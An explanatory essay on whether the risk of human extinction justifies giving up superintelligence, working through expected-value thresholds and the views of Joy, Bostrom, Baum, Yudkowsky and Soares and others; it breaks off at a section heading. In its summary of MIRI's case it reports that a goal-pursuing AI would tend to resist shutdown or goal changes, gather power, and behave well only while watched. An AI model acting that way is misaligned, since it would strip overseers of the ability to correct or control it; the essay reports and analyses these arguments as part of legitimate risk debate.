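# Can the risk of extinction justify giving up superintelligence? The expected-value arguments

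## What relinquishment means and how expected value is used to judge it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field. Several companies are trying to build it, and some leading AI researchers warn that it could wipe out humanity. Relinquishment means deciding not to develop a technology that people could develop. Whether the danger justifies relinquishing superintelligence depends on how likely things are to go wrong, how much good the technology would do, how people would fare without it, and whose lives count. Much of the debate therefore uses expected value, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability.

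Bill Joy, a co-founder and then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the word "relinquishment" into this debate with an essay in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics are more dangerous than earlier technologies because their products can copy themselves, and because small groups could misuse them without rare materials or large factories. Robotics included machines as intelligent as people, which Joy thought possible by 2030. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through." Joy considered and rejected escape into space and defensive shields as solutions. He concluded that people should stop developing the most dangerous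 technologies and leave some kinds of knowledge unsought. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, made before the international convention of 1972. He admitted that commercial technologies would be harder to police and would need inspections on an unprecedented scale.

Kurzweil, whose conversation with Joy had prompted Joy's thinking, shared much of the worry. But Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, held that giving up entire fields would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. He accepted only "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a ban on building nanotechnological devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

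The philosopher Max More was harsher in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called Joy's policy unworkable, because six billion people would never all agree to it, and unethical, because it would abandon billions to diseases that the same technologies might cure. More wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and to develop protections along with them.

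### Five different proposals

Kurzweil and Joy disagreed about how much to give up. With superintelligence, how long to give it up for matters just as much, and writers on all sides tend not to distinguish clearly between the possible answers.

Permanent relinquishment means that nobody builds superintelligence and nobody intends to build it later. Even the best-known advocates of a ban, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, stop a little short of this. They wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and want a global treaty of unlimited duration. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. The distinction matters because a very long delay and a permanent ban have very different downsides.

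A conditional prohibition lifts when stated conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called for one in October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text, whose signatories want the prohibition to stay until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports building it. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." Some other signatories sounded less conditional. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far" and the historian Yuval Noah Harari called it "completely unnecessary," which are reasons for never building it. If the conditions are never met, the prohibition becomes permanent in practice.

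Delay means postponing superintelligence in order to build it more safely. The delay can have a set length; in Bostrom's 2026 calculations, for example, the best option is often to wait a few years. Many people who call for a slowdown don't specify its length but do expect it to end. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one signatory of a 2026 letter on pacing AI development, who says the intended slowdown is temporary and would still leave progress much faster than it is today.

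Differential technological development changes the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, coined the phrase for slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. In biotechnology, that would mean advancing vaccines and antiviral drugs while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Bostrom offered it as a substitute for outright bans because he thought stopping a feasible technology with large commercial potential was probably impossible.

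The remaining option is to build as fast as possible. In the exchange of 2000, More's call for acceleration comes closest to this. Critics sometimes put Bostrom here too. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the 2026 paper as a case for accelerationism, which Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom concludes that, under many of the assumptions he tries, developers should move quickly until they have the capability, then pause briefly before deploying it in full. One can object that this policy is reckless, but it includes a planned delay, so arguing for it is not arguing for speed at every stage.

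### Expected value

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays $10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails has an expected value of 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $0, or $5. This is the average payout over many tosses. Someone who goes by expected value alone will pay up to $5 for the ticket.

Humanity can't develop superintelligence many times and observe how often each outcome occurs, so probability here has to mean a reasonable degree of belief given the available evidence. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, illustrates this with a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. Even if the cave is empty, it is unsafe for a visitor who cannot tell, and the visitor should stay out if the expected harm of going in outweighs the expected benefit.

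Joy never set out a calculation of this kind, but More thought his essay implied one and likened it to Pascal's Wager. Blaise Pascal found no rational proof for or against God, but recommended belief as the better bet because it requires little sacrifice and may win heaven, while unbelief risks hell. More conceded that relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it required little sacrifice and drastically cut the odds of extinction, but he denied both conditions. Joy doubted that people needed to risk extinction to gain "yet more knowledge and yet more things." The two men therefore disagreed about the odds and also about how much better life with the new technologies would be than life without them, a comparison that matters a great deal in expected-value arguments.

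### The risk threshold

*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) begins with a game of Russian roulette that pays a million dollars for pulling the trigger of a six-chamber revolver loaded with one bullet. Baum guesses that most readers would refuse. A person who is broke and sick with a disease that money could cure might accept. The risk of death is the same for both, but they differ in how good their lives already are and how much the money would improve them.

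The same reasoning gives a formula. Let S be the value of the future if superintelligence succeeds, F the value of the future if humanity forgoes it, and p the probability that building it ends in catastrophe. Give catastrophe the value zero, and suppose that S is larger than F, since otherwise there would be no reason to build. Then:

Expected value of building = (1 − p) × S + p × 0 = (1 − p) × S

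Expected value of forgoing = F

Forgoing is better when F is greater than (1 − p) × S. Dividing both sides by S and rearranging gives:

p > 1 − F/S

The right-hand side is the risk threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which giving up superintelligence has the higher expected value. In Baum's game p is one-sixth, so the player should refuse if their current life is worth more than five-sixths of life with the million dollars.

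Suppose forgoing superintelligence is worth 4 and success is worth 5. The threshold is 1 − 4/5, or 20%. If success is worth 100 instead, the threshold is 1 − 4/100, or 96%. Two people who both put the probability of catastrophe at 30% can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they value success differently. For the one who values it at 5, building has an expected value of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, which is less than 4, so that person should want humanity to abstain. The other values success at 100, which gives an expected value of 70, and should favor building. Bostrom's 2026 threshold of about 97% comes from an inequality of the same form, with value measured in years of life.

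Baum considers a similar case, in which launching an AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of doubling the population, with people living as well as before. If value is simply the number of people, F is 1, S is 2 and the threshold is exactly 50%, so launching and abstaining have the same expected value. A tenfold increase in population would put the threshold at 90%, and a thousandfold increase at 99.9%. Baum poses these cases as questions and does not recommend the gamble, but they do cast some doubt on the idea that value depends only on how many people there are.

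Catastrophe can be given the value zero without playing down extinction, as long as F and S both measure the distance above catastrophe. Someone who thinks the first example badly understates the loss could add 95 to both figures, making success worth 100 and forgoing worth 99. The gain from success is still 1, but the threshold drops from 20% to 1%. People who say that extinction outweighs every benefit often mean that humanity already has so much to lose that success could add only a little in proportion.

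The value of F also depends on which policy "forgoing" stands for. Suppose success is still worth 100 and permanent relinquishment 4, but the policy is a conditional prohibition with a 90% chance of ending in a launch that carries a 5% risk of extinction, and a 10% chance of never being lifted. Its expected value is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 4, or 85.9, which lowers the threshold for building now from a 96% risk to about 14%. These figures are invented, and they leave out everything lost during the wait. Still, they show that an argument that defeats permanent relinquishment may not defeat a conditional ban, so it matters that the two are so often called by the same name.

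### What the letters stand for

The catastrophe in these calculations is usually extinction, but writers in this field often use a wider notion. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. One of his examples is the first atomic test in 1945, which some physicists had feared might ignite the atmosphere. In 2013 he sorted existential risks into four classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, a technologically mature future that is flawed beyond repair, and a good one that is later ruined. Stagnation includes a stable world regime that blocks further technological change, so a permanent ban on superintelligence might itself count as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone under it lived comfortably. The arithmetic is clearer if we reserve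 the value zero for extinction and count any loss from stagnation as a reduction in F.

The probability p is the transition risk, the one-off danger that humanity incurs when someone launches superintelligence. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the term comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, and Bostrom had earlier called the same thing "step risk." In a stock example from Bostrom's 2002 paper, the builders tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The fear about the atomic test also concerned a one-off danger. Joy reports that a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and the worry ended once the bomb had exploded without igniting the air.

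Background risk, by contrast, builds up each year. It is the danger from causes other than superintelligence that continues while humanity waits, and it should be included in F. Baum cites an estimate of 0.1% to 1% for the yearly chance of nuclear war. If that chance stays constant, it compounds to between 10% and 63% over a century. Not every nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe, though Baum thinks the worst might be. Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who faces a small risk of death every day without surgery and a much larger one during the operation.

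A high background risk of extinction can make a dangerous gamble look reasonable. Baum asks whether humanity should launch an AI with a 50% chance of killing everyone if it would otherwise have a 60% chance of dying out from something else. Suppose that success would remove the other dangers and that survivors would be equally well off either way. F is then 40% of S and the threshold is 60%, so launching at a 50% risk has the higher expected value. Baum also concludes that improving the world by ordinary means makes the AI gamble less attractive. Peace treaties and cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, for example, raise F and so lower the threshold.

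Assigning values to S and F requires deciding whose lives count. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes in 2013, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second destroys all of future history. This is the impersonal view, on which good lives that would otherwise never exist add to the value of an outcome. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people could live on Earth for the billion years it may remain habitable, extinction would forfeit at least 10 million billion lives.

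On the person-affecting view, as used here, only effects on people who already exist count. The step from 99% to 100% is then the death of the last 1%, some 80 million people at today's population, which is dreadful but far smaller than the step before it. Waiting, however, becomes a serious harm, because the births of later generations do not make up for people who die before a cure arrives. Bostrom's 2026 paper puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view for that paper without claiming that it is correct. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse it all things considered, though it might form one part of a more plausible view.

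## The case that extinction risk is reason enough to forgo superintelligence

People who want superintelligence stopped rarely state their case in terms of S, F and p, but it rests on four premises: building superintelligence carries a substantial risk of catastrophe; the catastrophe would be total and irreversible; no benefit could make up for it; and life without superintelligence is tolerable, so humanity can choose not to build it. Advocates differ in which premises they rely on. Those who consider disaster nearly certain hardly need the other three, while those who put the risk at one in ten need strong claims about what people stand to gain and lose.

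### Why catastrophe might be likely

Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case almost entirely on the probability of extinction. They expect everyone to die if anyone, anywhere, builds superintelligence with methods like today's, and they mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the reasoning step by step.

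The case starts from the claim that AI progress won't stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding hardware to a machine is much easier than evolving a larger brain. The program AlphaGo Zero began with no knowledge of the board game Go and surpassed every human player in three days.

A superintelligence would also pursue goals, whether or not it had anything like human desires. MIRI means only that the system would keep steering events toward some outcome and find another route when blocked. The chess program Stockfish does this on a small scale, adapting to every move its opponent makes as it plays to win. Long, complicated tasks require the same persistence, and companies are trying to build it in. But a system this persistent will tend to resist people who try to switch it off or change its goal, since either would stop it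 from reaching that goal. It will also tend to gather power and resources, which help with almost any aim.

This would be welcome if the goal were a good one, but MIRI's researchers think developers can't ensure that. Engineers create a modern AI by running a training process that adjusts a neural network until its behavior scores well, rather than by writing goals into it. Many different inner goals could produce the same good behavior during training. The researchers compare this to evolution, which selected humans purely for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste guided people to nutritious food only until junk food became available.

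Engineers normally cope with such problems by trial and error. MIRI argues that the most serious problems with AI won't show up until a system is powerful enough to be dangerous, and a mistake at that point may leave nobody to correct it. Good behavior by weaker systems proves little, much as watching someone hold power in a board game, when they know you are watching, tells you little about whether to trust them with great power. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

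These steps explain why the risk might be high, but they don't yield a figure. Someone could accept that training produces flawed goals and still doubt that the flaws would be lethal, or expect lessons from systems just short of dangerous to carry over to stronger ones. That last point matters because the claim that there is a single critical try assumes those lessons mostly won't carry over. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, shares the worry, but MIRI quotes him putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at 10% on one occasion and the existential threat at more than 50% on another.

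Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reach near-certainty by a different route. In a 2023 article in *Nautilus*, they argued that controlling a self-improving AI is impossible, however long people work on it. Control would require people to explain the AI's choices, predict them, and verify both the explanations and the predictions. But anyone who could predict what a superintelligence would do would have to be about as intelligent as it is. People could therefore have only probabilistic confidence, which Hunt and Yampolskiy consider unacceptable with stakes this high. They add that safety has to last as long as humanity does, not just for a decade or two. That point has some force, because if control had only a 0.1% chance of failing each year, the chance of losing it within a thousand years would be about 63%.

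The argument from prediction is weaker. A novice can't predict a chess program's moves but can predict with great confidence that it will win, and people might likewise have good grounds to trust a system's aims without foreseeing its actions. A lack of certainty also doesn't imply a high probability of disaster. Hunt and Yampolskiy themselves disagree about the odds. In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Hunt recounts that Yampolskiy thought safety research might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, while Hunt guessed it would rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion. Both estimates are very low, but they differ by a factor of ten billion.

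### What could make up for extinction

The general form of the choice doesn't depend on any of these estimates. Baum calls it the "great downside dilemma", a gamble that would greatly improve the human condition if it paid off but might end civilization if it didn't. He gives two precedents. The atomic test of 1945 went ahead during a world war, although the physicists who had assessed its danger wrote that the question deserved further work. In 1974, though no emergency called for it, astronomers at the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico beamed a message toward a star cluster 25,000 light years away, without knowing whether anyone who received it would be friendly. Some people argue that nobody should send powerful signals into space until humanity understands the risks better, though Baum notes that this is controversial.

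Opponents of superintelligence think humanity's position is more like that of the astronomers. "There's no hurry to develop superintelligence," Hunt and Yampolskiy wrote. They think even a safer kind of AI would amount to Russian roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber." If five of the six chambers hold a bullet, a player should refuse unless winning would make life more than six times as valuable. Bostrom objects to the comparison because it assumes that declining is harmless, as it is in roulette, and he prefers his comparison with heart surgery.

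The claim that no benefit could compensate for extinction can mean either that the benefits are too small or that nobody would receive them. Yudkowsky and Soares make the second argument in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* They are "optimistic about how wonderful superintelligence could be" if it pursued good ends. They concede that people would die because of a delay, but argue that a hastily built superintelligence would kill the same people it was supposed to cure.

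Other people mean that extinction is so bad that no benefit would justify the risk. Baum comes close to this when discussing a plan to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. If a war or pandemic interrupted the spraying, temperatures would shoot up, which might destroy a civilization already in trouble. If humanity could survive ordinary global warming but not this sudden rebound, Baum thinks it may be best not to spray, however painful the warming and however unlikely the interruption. Taken literally, that gives survival priority over everything else. But he is less strict about AI. If war loomed, poverty was rampant and nothing else offered any hope, he thinks launching an AI might be the right choice for civilization's long-term success.

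A more moderate version of the argument does not rely on absolute priority. Baum also varies his population-doubling case by raising the chance of success to 51%. If only the number of people matters, launching has a slightly higher expected value than not launching, 1.02 to 1. Someone appalled by this result may think a second eight billion people would add much less value than the first. If they would add a tenth as much, success is worth 1.1, and the highest extinction risk that could justify launching falls from 50% to about 9%.

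### What people would give up

The strongest reason for haste is that people are dying now, so how tolerable life would be without superintelligence depends partly on medicine. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that medical research can continue without it. They mention gene therapy, cancer vaccines and AI built for narrow medical tasks. They also suggest preserving the brains of people who die until medicine can revive them. Brain preservation is a long shot because, unlike the other approaches, it relies on abilities that doctors may never have. Yudkowsky and Soares also raise the issue of consent. As far as they know, nobody has asked the sick whether they would put their families in severe danger for a possible cure, and nobody has asked the families.

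Their ban would forbid much more than superintelligence. Nobody knows how far AI can advance before it becomes dangerous, so prevention "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely," according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* on the book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It. The authors expect the ban to be necessary for decades. Governments would control production of specialized AI chips, inspect the data centers that hold them and outlaw research into more efficient algorithms. People might still be able to use existing systems such as ChatGPT on monitored chips.

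MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft agreement with strict limits. It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations, although by one estimate developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount by 2025. The agreement would allow narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation.

Yudkowsky and Soares come close to an expected-value argument when they defend a limit of about eight unmonitored high-end chips per person. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, they admit that something would be lost, but argue that a limit that is too low hampers a few people with interesting projects, while one that is too high means that everyone dies. The reasoning is sound if the danger is real and the loss is as small as they suggest, but the loss could grow. They warn that smaller numbers of chips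 will become dangerous as algorithms improve, and that stopping development later would restrict personal freedom more. Baum raised a similar problem in 2014, asking whether humanity would, or should, sacrifice much of its computing technology to avoid an AI catastrophe. All these losses reduce F in the threshold formula.

### When the bans would end

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by Yudkowsky and Soares, would forbid its members to develop superintelligence "by any means." It defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would last indefinitely, and any single member could block an amendment to its main text. The draft lists no conditions under which anyone could later build superintelligence.

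Yet its authors would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They reject a choice between now and never, and say the real alternative to rushing is to take the time to do the job properly. In practice, their proposal is for a very long delay. They left a plan for resuming development out of the treaty because they thought it would make agreement harder. *Why would making humans smarter help?* sets out their favorite idea. They don't think the problem of giving an AI the right goals is unsolvable, only far beyond present researchers. Biotechnology might produce people a step or two beyond Einstein, and a large group of them might solve it given years or decades. The authors admit that this is very uncertain and want humanity to explore other routes too. MIRI likewise presents its agreement as "breathing room," part of which would go to research on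 the safe design of superhuman minds.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition that would stay at least until most scientists agree that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in." Scientists would have to agree that developers will build superintelligence safely, not just that they could. The public could also refuse even if the risk were negligible. The signatories don't promise to lift the prohibition once both conditions are met, so people who never want superintelligence could sign as well.

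That openness may help explain the breadth of the support. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on October 22 that the signatories included Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories. The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites the organizers' own polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

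### What the threshold requires

The table applies the threshold formula to different levels of risk.

| Risk of catastrophe | Forgoing is better if it keeps more than | In other words, if success is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% of the value of success | 100 times life without it |
| 98% | 2% | 50 times |
| 90% | 10% | 10 times |
| 50% | 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 90% | 1.11 times |

If the probability of extinction is near 100%, the argument succeeds on almost any values. At Hunt's one-in-a-trillion odds of success, building superintelligence would make sense only if success were worth a trillion times as much as life without it. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on the probability, and even someone who loves the idea of superintelligence should want to wait.

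But "nearly certain" is too imprecise to settle the question. Bostrom's 97% threshold assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 if it is built and they survive. At a 98% risk, which matches Yampolskiy's more hopeful estimate, building it gives people an expected 28 years, so they should abstain. At 90%, it gives them 140 years, so they should build it. MIRI's "upward of 90%" includes risks above and below the threshold. And a person who counts trillions of possible future lives may value success so highly that even a 99% risk wouldn't justify giving up superintelligence forever.

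The option of building later makes the case for abstaining much stronger. Let q be the probability that humanity, having held off now, eventually builds superintelligence successfully. If the wait itself costs little, F is at least q × S, while building now is worth (1 − p) × S. Forgoing is then better whenever:

q > 1 − p

Because S has dropped out, the comparison no longer depends on how good success would be. At a 95% risk of extinction, a long delay is worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of ending well. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore admit that their plan for enhanced researchers will probably fail and still reasonably prefer it to building now. The argument's weak point is the harm of waiting, which is large for people who would die during the delay.

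Extinction is irreversible, whereas people who forgo superintelligence can decide to build it later. This favors a ban that humanity can lift, but not a permanent one, which would also be irreversible.

At a 10% risk, the case for forgoing superintelligence depends much more on what the alternative is worth. Bostrom reports that some people ask whether it wouldn't be wildly irresponsible to expose the whole species to even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation. If the alternative is to abstain for good, the expected-value argument works only if forgoing superintelligence keeps more than 90% of the value of success, which means that superintelligence could improve on life without it by no more than about a ninth. A healthy person who regards extra centuries of life as a modest bonus might believe that, but someone who is dying probably wouldn't. If the alternative is to build later, and success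 is worth vastly more than anything before it, the delay needs a better than 90% chance of ending in success. Humanity would have to survive the wait, lift the ban at some point and then launch superintelligence safely.

### Who would abstain for good

Few of these writers openly defend permanent abstention. Hunt and Yampolskiy ask for a pause while people consider the consequences, but their premises support a permanent one. If controlling superintelligence is impossible, scientists should never agree that it will be safe, and a ban that depends on their agreement should never end. In *Don't Build Gods*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy discusses the idea that safe general superintelligence is mathematically impossible. That makes him the closest to defending permanent abstention on grounds of risk.

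In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants humanity to "close the gates" to superintelligence and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means highly capable, autonomous AI that could lead to superintelligence. Proof that developers could control such systems wouldn't settle the matter for him, because he argues in the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* that even perfectly obedient AI could concentrate power in a few companies and provoke a war between nuclear-armed states. That argument is about the current path, however, and he allows that humanity might adapt to some of the disruption if it had much more time.

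Some people, including some of the Statement's signatories, think superintelligence is unnecessary or a step too far. They may well want it never to exist, but extinction risk can't be their whole reason. If further work reduced p to zero, (1 − p) × S would equal S. Anyone who still preferred the ban on expected-value grounds would have to believe that a perfectly safe superintelligence would leave the world no better off than it would be without one.

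## Bostrom's case against relinquishment and for differential development

Bostrom has two objections to giving up superintelligence permanently. He thinks a ban would probably fail, because someone would eventually build it anyway. He also thinks a ban that held forever would be a disaster, because humanity would lose almost everything its future could contain. Either claim could be true without the other.

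### Why a ban might not hold

*Existential Risks* argues in a single paragraph that people probably can't stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Bostrom has in mind a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, and technologies that people can develop without rare materials or large factories. Under those conditions, some people will always evade a ban, and the damage depends on what they make. A few illegal batches of an ozone-destroying chemical do little harm, so an imperfect ban is good enough. But one release of nanobots, microscopic robots that copy themselves by consuming organic matter, could destroy the biosphere.

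In that passage, Bostrom applied the point about single breaches only to nanobots. It also applies to AI if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that one superintelligence, built anywhere, would kill everyone. The point about enforcement applies less well to AI, because the most capable systems currently come from enormous data centers full of specialized chips, the kind of large facility that Bostrom's argument excludes. That could change if better algorithms let people do the same work on ordinary computers. The argument is therefore stronger against a ban meant to last for centuries than against one meant to last ten years.

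In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen says he thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. He compares bans to the locks on his house, which won't stop a determined burglar but still leave him better off. He also doubts that a technology's commercial potential is fixed. Opposition to nuclear power didn't end the industry, but it plausibly made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive that nobody developed them.

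The comparison with locks is a better argument for delay than for permanent abstention. If a single superintelligence is enough to end the world, a ban that holds for thirty years and then fails only postpones the end, unless people use that time to make the technology safer.

Bostrom allows that restraint could work in the short run. In another part of the 2002 paper, he imagines that a leading laboratory has built a general-purpose nanotechnological assembler before anyone can defend against dangerous replicators, and that other laboratories will soon catch up. He wants responsible nations to restrict and thoroughly monitor the use of assemblers until defenses are ready, and to pressure countries that refuse to join, using force as a last resort. He also suggests compensating the people of a country attacked for this reason. The plan assumes that governments can sometimes hold back a dangerous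 technology, though Bostrom doubts they could do it perfectly and forever.

He later gave a more general reason for that doubt in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), which proposed the "technological completion conjecture". Under this conjecture, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. It implies that decisions about research affect when a capability arrives, but not whether it does. If nobody pursues the direct route, people may find an indirect one, or general progress may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

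Anders Sandberg, a longtime colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, offers some historical support in *Differential Technology Development*. He mentions that Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew centuries before anyone flew a helicopter. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and builders had finished most of it by 1991. But people did eventually make these inventions, so they can't show how many feasible inventions nobody will ever make. Sandberg concedes that there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build, since the possible combinations of parts far outnumber the available resources. He considers this beside the point, because he is concerned with whether an advanced civilization could gain any significant capability that it, or some small group within it, wanted.

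Small groups are a particular problem because of what Sandberg and Bostrom call the "unilateralist's curse." Suppose any one of a hundred laboratories could build superintelligence, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, even though all of them mean well. With five laboratories, the chance is only about 5%, so even an imperfect ban could greatly reduce this risk if it kept the number of capable builders small.

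The conjecture doesn't prove that permanent relinquishment is impossible. Bostrom gives two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort to achieve, or humanity might never develop the only technology that provides some capability, even though science otherwise continues. Permanent relinquishment of superintelligence would be an example of the second, so anyone who thinks it can work already thinks the conjecture has an exception. Bostrom also notes that people may obtain a capability without ever using it. Humanity could learn how to build superintelligence and choose not to, but everyone with the knowledge and the means would have to keep making that choice.

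The conjecture also assumes that research continues, so a determined opponent of superintelligence could try to escape it by stopping science altogether. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom calls this unrealistic because it would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He adds that the losses would be so great that stopping science would itself be an existential catastrophe.

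Advocates of a permanent ban therefore need to stop one technology forever while the rest of science carries on. Bostrom accepts selective restraint in some cases. He thinks it would be sensible to discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy wouldn't make up for easier access to bombs. But he doesn't claim that such restraint could last forever.

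### Whether permanent abstention is a catastrophe by definition

Bostrom's 2013 category of permanent stagnation resembles what he called a "crunch" in 2002. A crunch is a disaster in which people survive but never reach "posthumanity," a society whose members live much longer and have much greater mental and physical abilities than we do. A misguided world government could cause a crunch by using surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt, and a permanent ban would most resemble this case. In "technological arrest," by contrast, the transition to posthumanity proves too difficult. But Bostrom also uses the term more loosely, for any failure to develop a technological civilization. He argues that people shouldn't blame technology for existential risk, because without it the chances of avoiding an existential disaster would be "nil."

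A critic could reply that this argument assumes what it should prove. Classifying a billion years of peaceful and comfortable life on Earth with extinction doesn't show that such a future would be terrible. Bostrom admits that his conclusion follows from the way he defined existential risk.

The definition causes serious problems when combined with "Maxipok," a decision rule Bostrom proposes in the same paper. Maxipok tells people to maximize the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. If permanent abstention from superintelligence is an existential disaster, it has no chance of an okay outcome. Maxipok then favors any gamble on superintelligence with some chance of success, even at a 99.9999% risk of killing everyone, and it does so without any estimate of how good the two futures would be. Bostrom presents Maxipok as a rule of thumb rather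 than an absolute principle, and people shouldn't rely on it when deciding about relinquishment.

Another passage shows that what counts as an existential risk depends heavily on one's values. Bostrom notes that if a desirable posthuman world has to include most of the people alive today, then even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because nearly all of those people would have died by then. He leaves open whether a desirable world has to include them.

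The threshold formula avoids the problem because it requires a number rather than a label. If extinction has a value of zero and life without superintelligence is worth living, F is greater than zero. The case against permanent abstention then depends on how small F is relative to S.

### The lives that a cosmic civilization could contain

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, made the estimate that best supports a very small ratio. He wanted to know how many people could have lived if an advanced civilization were already using the energy that stars now pour into empty space. To keep the figure low, he counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own. The calculation has four steps:

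1. The supercluster contains roughly 10^13 stars.
2. With advanced molecular nanotechnology, a civilization could use the resources of each star to perform about 10^42 computing operations per second. All the stars together would provide 10^13 × 10^42, or 10^55.
3. A human brain performs about 10^17 operations per second or fewer, and simulating its surroundings wouldn't add much. The supercluster could therefore support 10^55 ÷ 10^17, or 10^38, simulated people at once.
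4. If each person lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10^38 potential lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 10^29 lives per second.

Many people doubt that a simulated person would be conscious, so Bostrom also gives a figure for biological humans. If 10 billion of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people. The loss would then be more than 10^13 (ten trillion) potential lives per second.

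These figures matter to the decision only if creating more good lives makes the outcome better, as the impersonal view holds. Bostrom argues that people can accept this without being strict utilitarians, as long as they think a significant part of what matters adds up across lives and that value isn't discounted too steeply over time.

If humanity gave up superintelligence forever, never left Earth and survived there for a billion years, there would be 10^16 future lives by Bostrom's 2013 estimate. This estimate is generous to relinquishment because it ignores every other danger. The supercluster's biological population would live the same number of lives in about five minutes. The table uses 10^16 as F in the threshold formula and shows how small the chance of success would have to be before forgoing superintelligence became the better choice.

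| What success would bring | Lives (S) | Forgoing is better only if the chance of success is below |
|---|---|---|
| Biological people throughout the supercluster for a century | 10^23 | 1 in 10 million |
| The same for a billion years | 10^30 | 1 in 100 trillion |
| Simulated people for a billion years | 10^45 | 1 in 10^29 |

On the figures in the second row of the table, even Hunt's one-in-a-trillion odds of success would justify building superintelligence if the only alternative were never to build it. Some readers will see this as a strong argument against relinquishment, and others as a sign that the method is flawed. Bostrom himself used the numbers in 2003 to argue for safety over speed, because delay would lose far less value than extinction.

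### Reaching the stars without superintelligence

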